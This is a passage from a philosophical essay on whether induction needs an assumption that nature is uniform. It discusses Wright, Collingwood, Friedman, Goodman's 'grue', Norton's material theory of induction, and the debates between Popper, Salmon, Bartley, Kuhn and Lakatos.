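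I think this answers the charge of irrationality but not BonJour's question. We cannot fairly blame someone for failing to do what nobody could do. But an assumption is no more likely to be true because we all have to trust it. Wright gives scientists permission to rely on uniformity but does not say how probable it is.

### Wood spirits and oracles

If people can be entitled to accept some things without evidence, others may claim the same entitlement for their own beliefs. Wright himself asked what would prevent an entitlement to wood spirits, ectoplasm or gods. Wittgenstein had imagined people who consult an oracle instead of a physicist, and asked whether calling them wrong would only be using our own practice to attack theirs. He thought that reasons eventually run out and persuasion takes over, as when missionaries convert people.

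Wright's example of the dice suggests a reply to the case of the oracle. If the oracle predicts rain for tomorrow, anyone can check whether it rains. Its followers presumably also expect fire to cook their dinner and wells to contain water, so they use induction most of the time. A visitor could ask them to judge the oracle by the standards they already apply to their neighbours. They might make excuses for it, but they would not be relying on a complete alternative to induction.

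Wood spirits that never do anything observable are harder to deal with. We could never have evidence against them, and someone who claimed a special sense for detecting them could say that nothing more secure was available to check that sense against. Wright considered the similar case of someone who claims a special faculty for learning about other possible worlds. He replied that we may be entitled to trust that our faculties are working, but this does not entitle us to any particular view of what kinds of things they detect.

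But the reply also excludes things that Wright wanted to keep, such as the material world and other people's minds. He sketched another kind of entitlement that might cover these, but worried that it might also cover the wood spirits. In his later paper, he said that telling entitlements from prejudices was perhaps the greatest challenge left for his view.

The assumption that nature is uniform is in a better position than most of its rivals, because everyone who makes decisions has to trust that nature has some regularities. That includes people who believe in wood spirits, whereas nobody needs to believe in spirits to decide how to get to the station. This doesn't show that there are no spirits, but it shows why a person can consistently reject them and still trust in regularities.

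### Collingwood's absolute presuppositions

Wittgenstein gave the fact that he had never been on the moon as an example of something he could not seriously doubt. He wrote this when nobody could get there, and two men walked on the moon in the year his notes were published. He had allowed for this kind of change by comparing some propositions to the bed of a river, which channels the water but can itself shift over time. Wright (2004) discusses this passage in *Hinge Propositions and the Serenity Prayer*.

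The Oxford philosopher and historian R. G. Collingwood had already given a historical account of such assumptions in *An Essay on Metaphysics* (1940). He held that every statement answers a question and that every question has a presupposition. If I measure a wall to find out how long it is, I presuppose that my tape is accurate. This is a relative presupposition, because I can ask whether the tape is accurate and find out. An absolute presupposition lies behind questions but is never the answer to one. Collingwood imagined asking a pathologist how he knows that everything that happens has a cause. An honest answer would be that people in his job take this for granted, and that nobody discovered it the way they discovered microbes.

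Collingwood thought that only answers to questions could be true or false, and inferred that absolute presuppositions are neither. Looking for a proof of them would then be pointless. A philosopher could only describe what people at a given time presupposed, and Collingwood thought that these presuppositions had changed. On his account, Newton's followers assumed that some events have causes, and Kant's followers assumed that all events do. He thought that such assumptions give way under internal strains, when people's presuppositions no longer fit together.

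It is hard to accept that these assumptions are neither true nor false. The claim that every event has a cause implies that this patient's fever has one, which is surely either true or false. If it is false, so is the general claim. The pathologist may never ask whether everything has a cause, but that is a fact about him and his profession. Someone else could ask, and physicists have since debated whether some events happen by chance.

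### Euclid, Newton and Einstein

The American philosopher Michael Friedman also held that the deepest assumptions change, but he did not deny that they can be true. In *Dynamics of Reason* (2001), he argued that some principles in a scientific theory make it possible to test the rest. He took this idea from Kant but, following the German philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach, dropped Kant's claim that such principles hold for all time.

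His main example was the geometry of Euclid, in which the angles of every triangle add up to 180 degrees. Newton's first law states that a body with no force acting on it moves in a straight line at a constant speed. His law of gravitation states that the force between two bodies is proportional to

m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. Both laws use ideas from geometry, and Newton took that geometry to be Euclid's. Without some such geometry, the law of gravitation makes no prediction about where a planet will be next month. An astronomer could therefore test the law only by assuming the geometry.

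In 1859 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit was turning slightly faster than Newton's theory predicted. The modern figure for the discrepancy is about 43 seconds of arc per century, or roughly an eightieth of a degree. Le Verrier suggested that unseen matter near the sun was pulling on Mercury, and astronomers spent years searching for a planet they named Vulcan. In 1894 the American astronomer Asaph Hall proposed changing the exponent in Newton's inverse-square law from 2 to a very slightly larger number, but neither man suggested that Euclid's geometry might be wrong.

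Mathematicians had by then worked out other geometries, in which the angles of a triangle need not add up to 180 degrees. But the French mathematician Henri Poincaré argued in *Science and Hypothesis* (1902) that no measurement could force us to adopt one. If observations of starlight seemed to conflict with Euclid, we could always say that light does not travel in straight lines. Poincaré expected everyone to prefer that explanation because Euclid's geometry was simpler. His argument applies Duhem's point about groups of hypotheses to geometry.

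Physicists did the opposite. In Albert Einstein's general theory of relativity (1915), matter curves space and time together, and a planet follows the straightest path available through them. Euclid's geometry is then only an approximation, though an excellent one in a laboratory. The theory gave the right figure for Mercury without any extra matter. It also predicted that starlight passing the edge of the sun would bend by 1.75 seconds of arc, twice as much as Newton's theory implied. British expeditions that photographed the eclipse of 1919 reported about 1.6 and 2.0 seconds.

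The American philosopher W. V. Quine argued in 1951 that we test all our beliefs against experience together, so geometry differs from other hypotheses only in being harder to give up. Friedman objected that Quine overlooked the order of events. Mercury's orbit had been a known problem for over fifty years, but it became evidence against Euclid only when Einstein had a theory that used another geometry. To develop that theory, he needed the mathematics that Bernhard Riemann had introduced in 1854 and a long philosophical debate about what geometry describes. He also took a familiar experimental result, that all bodies fall at the same rate whatever they are made of, and used it as the principle connecting the new geometry to observation.

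Friedman is right that the evidence could not have done this alone. Physicists can recover most of Einstein's predictions by supposing that space and time are flat, and that gravity distorts every ruler and clock so that we never notice the flatness. Most of them see no reason to believe in a flat background that no instrument could detect, but this is a judgement about which theory is better that no measurement forces them to make.

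The evidence still mattered. If Mercury had moved exactly as Newton's theory predicted, and if the starlight had bent half as much, physicists would have had good reason to reject Einstein's theory and little reason to give up Euclid. Physicists may therefore replace a principle that nobody can test within one theory, partly because a rival fits the observations better.

The same may not be true of uniformity. Einstein replaced the geometry in Newton's physics, but like Newton, he assumed that the same laws hold everywhere and at all times. Without that assumption, the 1919 eclipse photographs would have shown only how light bent near the sun that day.

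## The view that each inference rests on its own local facts

Mill, Russell and Wright disagreed about how anyone could be justified in relying on the uniformity of nature, but all three thought that induction needs very general assumptions. Other philosophers deny this. On their view, a chemist who generalises about melting points relies on facts about chemical elements, a baker relies on facts about bread, and neither needs a principle about nature as a whole. Their case begins with a puzzle about the colour of emeralds.

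### Green and grue

Goodman set out the puzzle in lectures he gave in London in 1953, which appear in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1983). Suppose a jeweller has examined 500 emeralds and found them all green. Goodman invented the word "grue" for anything that is either examined before a certain time, say midnight tonight, and green, or not examined before then and blue. The jeweller has examined the 500 emeralds before midnight and they are green, so they are all grue as well.

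The rule that if all observed As have been B, the next A will be B can give contradictory predictions from the same evidence. If B is "green", the rule predicts that an emerald first examined tomorrow will be green. If B is "grue", it predicts that the same emerald will be grue, which means blue, since nobody will have examined it before midnight.

The puzzle doesn't require any emerald to change colour. The jeweller's stones will still be green tomorrow, and still grue because she examined them in time. The two predictions differ only about stones that nobody has seen yet.

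Goodman argued that "grue" can't be dismissed just because its definition mentions a time. He defined a second word, "bleen", which applies to things examined before midnight if they are blue, and to all other things if they are green. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue if examined before midnight and bleen otherwise, so they could make the same objection to "green".

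Other examples are less artificial. Goodman pointed out to a lecture audience that every word they had heard him say came before the last sentence of the lecture, and said he hoped this did not lead them to expect the same of every word to come. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who has been under 40 on all her birthdays so far, which is no reason to think she will be under 40 on the next.

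These examples are a problem for the claim that the future resembles the past. If tomorrow's emerald is green, it will resemble the earlier ones in being green, and if it is blue, it will resemble them in being grue. The claim that the future resembles the past in some respect therefore gives us no reason to expect green rather than blue. The claim that it does so in every respect contradicts itself, since tomorrow's emerald cannot be both green and grue. A useful principle would have to specify which respects matter, and these seem to differ between emeralds and birthdays.

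Goodman thought that we may extend "green" to new cases, but not "grue", because of how people have used these words in past predictions. But it is odd to treat the history of a word as a guide to the color of emeralds still underground. If our ancestors had always used "grue" instead, his account would have justified expecting blue emeralds.

### One presupposition or many

In 1988 the American philosopher Elliott Sober suggested a different lesson. He agreed that every inductive inference has some presupposition, but denied that there must be one presupposition that they all share. Everybody has a mother, but nobody is the mother of everybody. If P(i, u) means that inference i presupposes u, the point is that

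∀i ∃u P(i, u) does not imply ∃u ∀i P(i, u)

Logicians call this mistake a quantifier shift. Sober and, later, Samir Okasha argued that Hume's argument depends on it. If they are right, the weak premise is P2, that the inference about the next loaf presupposes the uniformity principle.

Hume's defenders could join all the separate presuppositions into one long one, but no single inference would need all of it. The inference about the loaf, for example, needs no facts about planets. They could instead claim only that nature has some regularities. Every inductive inference does need that claim, but it is too weak for a jeweller to work out from it whether to expect green or blue. Norton (2014) argues in *A Material Defense of Inductive Inference* that every candidate for a universal principle is either false or empty.

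Sober's own example was the sunrise. If someone asks why past sunrises are evidence for another tomorrow, we can cite a theory of how the planets move. If they ask why we believe the theory, we can cite other observations and other theories. Hume's circle then becomes a regress, because each answer can be questioned in turn.

Sober did not think that this view could justify induction. An observation supports a hypothesis only given some background theory, and this remains true however far back we trace the justification. Observations alone can therefore never support a prediction. He concluded that Hume's scepticism was correct, but that Hume's argument for it was not.

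Okasha was more hopeful, and suggested that an infinite regress might be less bad than a vicious circle. He also argued that scientists don't follow fixed rules of induction, and that it would be a mistake to follow them, because following such a rule means assuming that the world is a certain way whatever the evidence shows. He gave revising probabilities as an example of learning without rules. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, people who learn this way do follow a rule, since they always replace the old probability of a hypothesis with its probability given the new evidence.

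Marc Lange objected in *Okasha on inductive scepticism* that the sceptic's argument concerns cases where we have very little background theory, and that scientists sometimes face such cases. A theory of planetary motion helps us predict the sunrise, but the first people to study the sky had no such theory.

### Bismuth, wax and radium

The philosopher of science John Norton, of the University of Pittsburgh, has developed the idea into what he calls the material theory of induction. In a 2003 paper, he compared two inferences, which de Grefte, in *Epistemic Benefits of the Material Theory of Induction*, sets side by side:

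- Some samples of the element bismuth melt at 271 °C, so all samples of bismuth do.
- Some samples of wax melt at 91 °C, so all samples of wax do.

The inferences about bismuth and wax both have the form "some As are B, so all As are B", but only the one about bismuth is good. Norton argues that a fact about chemistry licenses it, namely that samples of the same element generally agree in physical properties such as melting point. There is no such fact about wax, because "wax" covers many different mixtures. Beeswax, for example, melts at about 63 °C.

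The word "generally" matters because some elements come in several forms with different properties, as carbon does in diamond and graphite. A chemist who generalises about bismuth therefore takes the risk that it has another form with a different melting point. Because of this risk, Norton (2014), in *A material dissolution of the problem of induction*, denies that he is turning induction into deduction by adding an unstated premise.

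The fact about elements has its own evidence. Chemists worked out which substances are elements, and physicists found that samples of an element consist of the same kind of atom, mostly arranged in the same way. This explains why the samples usually behave alike.

Norton uses Marie Curie's work on radium to show how selective scientists are when they generalise. After years of work, Curie had isolated a tenth of a gram of radium chloride. From this one sample, she concluded that radium chloride crystals formed in very acid solution are elongated needles, exactly like those of barium chloride. Her sample was also in Paris and roughly at room temperature, but she did not generalise those properties to all radium chloride.

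According to Norton, Curie's conclusion rested on a principle named after the French mineralogist René Just Haüy, that each crystalline substance generally has one characteristic crystal form. The evidence for this principle came from long study of what crystals consist of and how their atoms can pack together. Such conclusions became reliable only after difficult mathematical work had shown that all crystals fall into seven families. The principle has exceptions, such as calcium carbonate, which forms both calcite and aragonite. Another principle, that chemically similar substances form similar crystals, also supported Curie's conclusion.

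The theory answers Mill's question of why a single instance is sometimes enough for a generalisation when thousands are sometimes not. Curie needed only one sample because Haüy's Principle allowed her to treat it as typical. Europeans had seen many white swans before they found black ones in Australia, but they knew of no fact about birds that ruled out swans of another colour.

Norton thinks that the puzzle about emeralds also disappears. Crystallographers worked hard to find the few properties that carry over from one sample of a mineral to the rest. Being grue is not one of them, and he doubts that being green is either. Emeralds are, by definition, crystals of the mineral beryl that impurities have coloured green, so no one needs induction to learn that they are all green. This is true, but a sceptic can easily change the example by inventing a word for crystals that are needles if somebody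 examines them before midnight and cubes otherwise. Haüy's Principle rules this out only if the principle will still hold after midnight.

### What comes after 1, 3, 5, 7

Norton also asks what number comes after 1, 3, 5, 7. We cannot infer the answer by any logic until we know where the numbers come from. If they are the right-hand page numbers of a book, the next is 9. If they are the decimal digits of 359/2,645, the next is 2. If they are drawn from a lottery machine, the next could be any number still in the machine.

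The same numbers appear in Galileo's work on falling bodies. He found that the distances a body falls in successive equal intervals of time are in the ratio 1 to 3 to 5 to 7. Many series begin like this, so he needed some further fact to tell him how this one continues. Norton suggests that the ratios were the same whatever unit of time Galileo used. For example, if we double the unit, the distances become

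1 + 3, 5 + 7, 9 + 11, 13 + 15 = 4, 12, 20, 28

which are again in the ratio 1 to 3 to 5 to 7.

Very few laws have this feature. Mathematicians can now show that the total distance must be proportional to tᵖ, where t is the time and p is some positive number. The distance that the body covers in the t-th interval is then proportional to

tᵖ − (t − 1)ᵖ

The second distance is three times the first, so 2ᵖ − 1 = 3 and p = 2. The remaining distances are then the next odd multiples of the first (5, 7, 9 and so on), so two measurements fix the whole series.

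The fact that Galileo relied on is local in Norton's sense because it does not hold for every falling body. A body falling through a thick liquid approaches a steady speed, and the time this takes sets a scale for its motion, so the ratios depend on the unit.

The example also shows how much the theory depends on these facts. If the ratios are the same for every unit of time, Galileo's law follows from his measurements by mathematics alone. But he can only have tried some units on some occasions, so he had to infer that the ratios would be the same for the rest. On Norton's theory, that inference also needs a fact to license it.

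### Whether anyone has to know the facts

One way to avoid a regress is to say that beliefs need justification but facts do not. Norton wrote in 2003 that facts can justify an induction whether or not the scientist is aware of them. But he also wrote in the same paper that we must already know one fact to learn another by induction. In *A Tale of Two Nortons*, Skeels treats these as two different theories and argues that neither solves Hume's problem.

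The philosopher Thomas Kelly had noticed the difference in 2010. He argued that if a fact can justify an inference even when nobody has any reason to believe that fact, then the fact that we live in an orderly world could by itself justify induction. People who believe in general rules of induction could appeal to that fact too, so they would not need Norton's theory. Kelly concluded that Norton must require scientists to know the facts.

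De Grefte makes a related objection. He takes Hume's problem to be that we cannot show that induction is justified, even if it is. The problem therefore troubles only people who think that whatever justifies a belief must be part of the believer's own mental life. Externalists reject that requirement, and Pincock reads Russell as one of them. De Grefte argues that Norton's theory also implies externalism, and suspects that the externalism is what removes the problem.

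Ruth Weintraub asked whether we could be justified in our conclusion about bismuth if we wrongly thought that it was not an element. Norton (2021), in a draft chapter for *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference*, agrees that we could not, but blames our false belief rather than his logic. He says his theory is about which statements support which, not what anyone may believe. He adds that people who reject externalism can also use his theory, by finding out what the relevant facts are.

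Separating logic from belief answers Weintraub, but it does not help a chemist decide whether to expect the next sample to melt at 271 °C. She needs some reason to think that elements are uniform. Norton accepts that such facts should have their own support, so he still has to address the regress.

### Where the regress goes

Norton thinks the regress is harmful only to people who believe in general rules of inference. They might justify generalising from instances by saying that its reliability best explains its past success. They would then need to justify inferring the best explanation, perhaps by saying that this rule has passed severe tests, and they would soon run out of rules.

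Asking what supports a fact leads only to more science. Norton gives the example that nobody can build a perpetual motion machine, because energy is conserved. In a popular lecture in the winter of 1862–63, the German physicist Hermann von Helmholtz explained why scientists believed that energy is conserved. He went through falling weights, steam engines, chemical reactions and batteries, and in each case found that when a capacity for work disappears in one form, it reappears in another. His examples rested on measurements such as James Joule's of how much heat a given amount of work produces.

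But the facts that license inferences need support too. Norton had suggested in his 2003 paper that some chains of justification might end in "brute facts of experience". Okasha objected that if such facts can support conclusions about the unobserved on their own, it is hard to see why other inferences need a further fact to license them. John Worrall, another critic, argued that a general claim must appear somewhere in the chain for the first time. Kelly argued that just before we acquired our first piece of inductive knowledge, we would have known only particular observations and what followed from them by deduction, none of which could license a generalisation.

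Norton illustrates the difficulty with the morning star and the evening star. An astronomer with a complete record of where each has appeared in the sky would still need to assume that such bodies move continuously before she could conclude that both are the planet Venus, which goes on existing while out of sight. This assumption is Russell's postulate of continuity, applied to planets. It follows from Newton's laws, but physicists learned those laws by induction.

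### Norton's arch

In his 2014 reply, Norton compares science to an arch, in which each stone depends on stones above it as well as below. He rejects the assumption that science is built like a tower, with each general claim resting only on less general ones. When astronomers fit a curve to the observed positions of Venus, they choose an ellipse because Newton's law of gravitation implies that planets move in ellipses. But Newton also showed that the orbits would not be so very nearly closed if the force did not weaken with the square of the distance. The orbits are therefore evidence for the same law that astronomers use to choose the ellipse. Hall relied on this connection when he tried to explain Mercury's motion by changing the exponent in the law.

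Norton compares hypotheses in science to the scaffolding that holds up an unfinished arch. A scientist may assume a general fact without evidence and use it to license an inference, provided she later looks for evidence of the fact and gives up the inference if she finds none. Einstein's 1905 proposal that light comes in small packets of energy began as a conjecture of this kind and is now a settled part of physics. The first induction could have relied on a guess in the same way.

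Norton also doubts that there was ever a first induction, because even understanding "the ball is red" requires knowing something general about balls and colours. He suggested that evolution might have given people some general beliefs, since babies like sweet things and avoid heights. He later regretted speculating about early humans, which he thought did not belong in a theory of logic.

The philosophers Gerhard Schurz and Paul Thorn objected in 2020 that the facts that justify our inferences must become more and more general. An inference about bismuth, for example, would rest on a fact about all elements, which would rest on a wider fact, until we reach a claim about the whole of nature. Norton replies that they overlooked his 2014 paper, and that more general facts can support less general ones or the reverse. He is right about how support works, since planetary orbits support the more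 general law of gravitation.

An arch involves circular reasoning. Salmon imagined a crystal gazer who looks into his crystal ball to find out whether crystal gazing is reliable. Norton thinks circular reasoning is harmful if it leads to a contradiction or leaves open what we should believe. The crystal gazer's reasoning leaves this open, because followers of many other bad methods could defend them in the same way. Rival scientific theories may also each be coherent for a time, but Norton thinks further evidence usually favours one of them.

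Peter Achinstein, Kelly and Worrall doubted that scientists can do without general rules. The chemist and the crystallographer both seem to follow the same rule, which is to expect the next case to match what generally happens. Norton says that the meaning of "generally" varies with the subject. He also compares his licensing facts to statements of the form "if A then B", which both describe the world and allow us to infer B from A. But this comparison also supports his critics, because the same rule governs reasoning with all "if" statements, whatever they are about.

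A harder problem is that the same observations could support a quite different system of beliefs. Suppose someone believes that our chemistry and physics hold only until midnight tonight. She thinks that, until then, samples of an element agree in their melting points, crystals keep their characteristic forms, and so on. Her beliefs support one another as well as ours do and fit everything that anyone has observed. Norton would say that at most one of the two systems is true and that further evidence will show which, but we cannot have that evidence before midnight.

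Norton answers people who replace every term in science with one like "grue" by saying that changing everything amounts to changing nothing. But the science they end up with is not our own in other words, because it gives us no reason to expect bismuth to melt at 271 °C tomorrow. A physicist could reasonably object that nothing in physics makes midnight special. All her evidence for this comes from before midnight, however, so she needs a further claim about what happens afterwards to make it relevant. Every claim about tomorrow in the arch depends in this way on another claim about tomorrow.

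This was Sober's reason for remaining a sceptic. Norton answers that Sober wants observations to support predictions without help from any wider theory, and that no science has ever worked like that. Like Wright, Norton rejects the sceptic's demand rather than meeting it.

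## Popper's view that science is criticism and needs no such assumption

The views described so far all accept that scientists use induction, but disagree about what entitles them to it. The Austrian-born philosopher Karl Popper agreed with Hume that nothing can justify induction, but thought that science could do without it and use deduction instead. If he was right, scientists do not have to know that nature is uniform, because nothing in their method depends on it.

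### Refutation and corroboration

In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934), Popper changed Hume's argument slightly, turning its circle into an infinite regress. Suppose a scientist needs a principle of induction to get from her observations to a law. The principle is not a truth of logic, so she must learn it from experience too. For that she needs a second principle, about principles like the first, then a third, and so on without end. Norton explains in *The Rise and Fall of Karl Popper's Anti-inductivism* that Popper preferred a regress because Russell had shown that self-referential statements can lead to contradictions, and Popper did not want anyone to dismiss the problem as a puzzle of that sort.

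Popper's alternative relies on the fact that a failed prediction can refute a theory by deduction alone, but no number of successful predictions can prove one.

Salmon (1981), in *Rational Prediction*, tells a story that illustrates how a single observation can refute a general theory. A physicist waiting for take-off asked a boy with a helium balloon which way it would move when the plane accelerated. The boy thought it would move towards the back, and the physicist disagreed. The balloon moved forward, which refuted the theory that everything free to move in an accelerating cabin moves backwards. Watching any number of pens roll to the back would not have proved that theory.

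Popper thought that scientists should propose bold theories, which rule out a great deal, and then try to refute them. The best tests check predictions that we would expect to fail if we did not have the new theory. His model was Einstein, whose prediction about starlight could easily have failed at the eclipse of 1919. Popper later described science as "bold speculative guesses controlled by merciless criticism". He also used falsifiability to distinguish science from other subjects, counting a theory as scientific only if some possible observation would contradict it.

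Popper called a theory corroborated when it had survived severe tests. For him, its degree of corroboration was "merely a critical report on the quality of past performance", and did not show that the theory was true or even probable.

Popper believed that nature is orderly and that at least one true law of nature exists. But he classed this belief as metaphysics, because no observation could refute it, and he denied that it was a premise of his method. It only gave scientists a reason to look for laws. If there are no true laws, scientists will never find one, but their refutations will still be valid.

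Refutation is less simple in practice than in logic, partly because, as Duhem pointed out, a failed prediction counts against a whole group of assumptions. The German philosopher Hans Reichenbach also objected that observations are themselves only probable, so no refutation is purely deductive. Popper accepted that scientists have to decide which reports to believe. He counted a theory as refuted only if scientists could reproduce the result that contradicted it, and calling a result reproducible makes a claim about cases that nobody has observed. But Popper could treat that claim as another conjecture to test. Refutations are then as provisional as theories, which he could accept because he never thought that science needed certainty.

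### Why build on the tested theory?

An engineer designing a bridge wants to know how steel will behave next year. The usual theory implies that it will behave much as it does now. A rival theory implies that it will do so only until the day the bridge opens, and then become as weak as chalk. No observation has refuted either theory. If corroboration is only a report on past tests, it is hard to see why the engineer should rely on the usual theory.

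Salmon had raised this objection in the 1960s. Our observations and reports of how theories have done in tests describe only the past and the present. To predict anything, we have to add a general theory, and there are always infinitely many unrefuted theories that give incompatible predictions. Salmon complained that Popper had given no reason at all for preferring one of these predictions, though he did not ask for certainty about which would come true.

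A theorist may have good reason to prefer the usual theory because it is simpler and more informative, or because the rival is contrived. A theorist can learn a lot from a false prediction. But these reasons are not enough for an engineer, whose bridge could collapse if the prediction is false.

Even the rule against using refuted theories helps less than it seems to. The balloon refuted the theory that loose objects always move backwards in an accelerating plane, but not the theory that they will do so from tomorrow on. To ignore the second theory because the first has failed, we have to assume that the past is a guide to the future.

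Popper's colleague John Watkins replied in 1968 that when someone must choose between two theories and the stakes favor neither, it is rational to choose the better corroborated one because she has nothing else to go on. Salmon pointed out that she could toss a coin, or choose the theory that takes fewer letters to write down. Watkins presumably meant that she has no other rational basis for choosing. But even if all the alternatives were irrational, it would not follow that choosing the better corroborated theory is rational.

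Popper wrote in 1972 that no method is more rational than critical discussion, so we may use its results in practice. Salmon answered that if Hume was right, we could say the same of Chinese fortune cookies, because nothing would be more rational than anything else. In 1974, Popper added that we should not rely on any theory, but should prefer the best tested one as a basis for action. He suggested that we think of this as criticising a plan of action rather than choosing a theory. For example, if an engineer proposed a bridge that ignored what we know about steel, her colleagues would use tested theories to criticise the design and would reject it.

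Popper saw that this does not settle the question, since one could still ask why scientists should use tested theories instead of phrenology, the practice of judging character from bumps on the skull. He answered that we should adopt critical methods that have themselves withstood severe criticism. This argument is rule-circular, because it recommends what has survived criticism so far on the grounds that the recommendation has itself survived criticism. Popper would not have accepted such an argument for induction.

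Popper also insisted that theories make predictions about the future and that reports of corroboration do not. Salmon agreed, but noted that Popper advised us to act on the best corroborated theory. He compared this advice to a "No smoking" sign, which makes no prediction but still affects what people do. The advice determines which predictions we act on, so Popper still needed to give a reason for following it.

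Salmon suspected that Popper found the advice obvious because he believed in an orderly world. The blog post *Criticism of Salmon on Popper* (2010) defends Popper by pointing out that this belief is itself a conjecture, and that observations do not imply anything about the future merely because there are regularities. That is correct, but the engineer needs more than a belief in regularities. She has to assume that theories which have passed severe tests will generally keep doing better than their rivals, which is an inductive assumption.

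The philosopher Alan Musgrave, who had studied under Popper, tried to avoid it by distinguishing reasons for believing a theory from reasons for thinking it true. He held that surviving criticism gives us only the first kind. His view resembles Wright's entitlement and has the same limitation, since it gives the engineer no reason to think her bridge will stay up.

Taliga (2026), in *On comprehensively critical rationalism, relativism, and fake criticism*, writes that he and others who share Popper's approach do not claim to have good reasons to expect that their norms will help them reach the truth. I think this position is consistent, but few engineers could hold it at work. Popper showed that someone could invent and refute theories without assuming that nature is uniform, but not that anyone could sensibly act on the unrefuted theories without assuming something like it.

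Scientists also claim more for their theories than Popper allowed. Norton gives the example of the 2021 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which describes human influence on the climate as unequivocal and uses "virtually certain" for findings with a probability of at least 99 per cent. The report mentions Popper once in nearly 2,400 pages. Popper could have replied that scientists misunderstand the logic of their own work. But governments consult the panel to find out what will probably happen if they go on burning coal, and they could not learn that from a list of theories that nobody has yet refuted.

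### An irrational faith in reason

Popper's method also depends on people being willing to listen to criticism. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he considered someone who refuses to accept anything that argument or experience cannot support. Neither argument nor experience can support that policy, so by their own standard they should give it up. Argument will not persuade people to be rational, because it only works on those who already care about arguments. Popper concluded that whoever decides to be rational has "an irrational faith in reason". He recommended this faith on moral grounds, because he thought people who put passion above argument end up settling disputes by force.

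His American student William Bartley thought this conceded too much. In *The Retreat to Commitment* (1962), he argued that if everyone has to start from an irrational commitment, a Christian may choose Christ as freely as Popper chose reason, and nobody can criticise either for it. Salmon had the same worry about Russell's postulates.

Bartley's solution was to give up the demand for justification. On his view, a rational person keeps everything she believes open to criticism, including her standards of criticism and her decision to be rational, instead of trying to prove her starting points. She may hold any position that has survived severe examination. This view, which he called comprehensively critical or pancritical rationalism, would remove the need for faith. Agassi (2012) recalls in *Critical Rationalism, Comprehensive or Qualified* that Bartley called Popper a fideist, someone who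 bases his beliefs on faith, which annoyed Popper and caused ill feeling between them.

John Post, an American philosopher, found an apparent paradox in Bartley's position. Consider these two claims:

- A: All positions are open to criticism.
- B: A is open to criticism.

A implies B, so if B is false, A is false. But an argument that shows A to be false is a criticism of A, which makes B true. Anyone who tried to refute B would therefore confirm it. B then seems immune to criticism, in which case A is false.

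The paradox assumes that a position is open to criticism only if somebody could show it to be false. Bartley rejected this assumption, and Taliga has since made the reply more precise. People can criticise a claim without refuting it, just as an accountant can check a sum that turns out to be correct. B may therefore be open to criticism even if every criticism of it fails. Taliga proposes that we can criticise a position if we can work out its consequences and see whether they conflict with something we value, such as truth.

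Cíntora (2024), in *Pancritical Rationalism Re Examined*, accepts that this removes the paradox but thinks it admits too many beliefs. He imagines a creationist who reads Genesis literally and invents a new hypothesis whenever the evidence goes against him. The creationist values agreement with Genesis most, so by his own values his belief survives every criticism. Taliga replies that the creationist is engaged in "fake criticism", because he is trying to save his belief rather than find out what is wrong with it. But Taliga admits that he cannot justify the values he uses to make this distinction.

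Cíntora's other objection is that nobody can criticise logic, or the value of argument, without relying on them. He infers that both are dogmas, meaning beliefs that can be neither justified nor criticised without circularity. One has to use some logic to criticise logic, but this does not always protect the logic being criticised. In 1901, Russell used ordinary reasoning to find a contradiction in the kind of system on which the German logician Gottlob Frege had tried to base arithmetic, and Frege acknowledged the problem. It is harder to see how anyone could give up the rule against contradictions, because without it we would have no reason to object to one.

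Bartley shows that Popper was wrong to call the starting point irrational, though not that we can start from nothing. Popper called it irrational because no argument could support it without circularity. But he already held that scientists may accept theories without supporting argument, provided they are willing to give them up, and he could have said the same about the decision to be rational. After discussions with Bartley, Popper changed one passage in later editions to describe an act of faith that was at least tentative.

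Imre Lakatos, a Hungarian-born philosopher who taught with Popper in London, complained that Bartley's view was empty. He argued that declaring all one's beliefs open to criticism means little unless one also specifies what sort of criticism would count.

### When scientists refuse to give up

Scientists spend little of their time trying to refute their own theories. The American historian of science Thomas Kuhn made this point at a 1961 Oxford symposium, in a paper published two years later as *The Function of Dogma in Scientific Research*. Students of physics or chemistry mostly learn from textbooks, by working through problems that others have already solved. They rarely compare the current theory with its rivals, and they come to take it for granted.

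Kuhn thought this was useful. Researchers who do not keep arguing about fundamentals can put years into detailed work that would otherwise seem pointless. They also know what to expect, so they notice when something goes wrong. An astronomer with no firm idea of where a planet should be would not be troubled to find it slightly out of place. When enough such problems build up, some scientists begin to doubt the theory, and eventually most may replace it. Kuhn's "dogma" therefore still allows scientists to change their minds.

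Kuhn's disagreement with Popper was partly one of emphasis. In a paper in Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*, Kuhn wrote that he and Popper drew many of the same conclusions from the same facts. Popper thought that scientists should defend their theories with some determination, because otherwise they would never find out how good the theories were.

Lakatos tried to combine the two views. He held that scientists work in research programmes, each with a "hard core" of claims they agree not to give up. In Newton's programme, these were the laws of motion and of gravitation. When a prediction fails, scientists change other assumptions, which Lakatos called the protective belt. For example, Uranus strayed from the path astronomers had calculated for it. Le Verrier kept Newton's laws and proposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it, and in 1846 astronomers in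 Berlin found Neptune within a degree of the position he had predicted. He later proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, but astronomers never found it.

Lakatos called a programme progressive if such changes lead to new predictions, some of which succeed, and degenerating if they only explain away failures. But he accepted that a degenerating programme might recover, and he set no deadline for abandoning it.

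Einstein's career shows how hard it can be to judge this at the time. In 1925, Dayton Miller, the president of the American Physical Society, reported detecting the earth's motion through the ether, the medium once thought to carry light. This contradicted Einstein's special theory of relativity. As Norton recounts, Einstein wrote that his theory could not survive if others confirmed the result, but that there was practically no chance of this, and he advised his readers to bet against Miller. Other physicists looked for the effect without finding it. In 1955 a team led by Robert Shankland attributed Miller's readings largely to temperature differences around his apparatus, so giving up the theory in 1925 would have been a mistake.

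Einstein had been less fortunate with an early version of general relativity, which he published in 1913 with the mathematician Marcel Grossmann. He had hoped that its equations would keep the same form in all coordinate systems, but they did not. He then devised an argument that no acceptable theory could have this feature, instead of looking for better equations. He and his friend Michele Besso also calculated that the theory explained less than half of the discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, but no record shows that this worried him. He defended the theory for about two years, then gave it up in 1915 and returned to equations of the kind he had argued against. With these he soon obtained the right figure for Mercury.

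### Telling an assumption from a dogma

Einstein was right to hold out against Miller and wrong to hold out for his theory of 1913, but neither belief was a dogma in the sense used here, which is a belief whose holder would let no evidence or argument change it. To find out whether someone holds a belief in this way, one can ask two questions:

- Can she name, in advance, a result or an argument that would lead her to give up the belief, or at least to trust it less?
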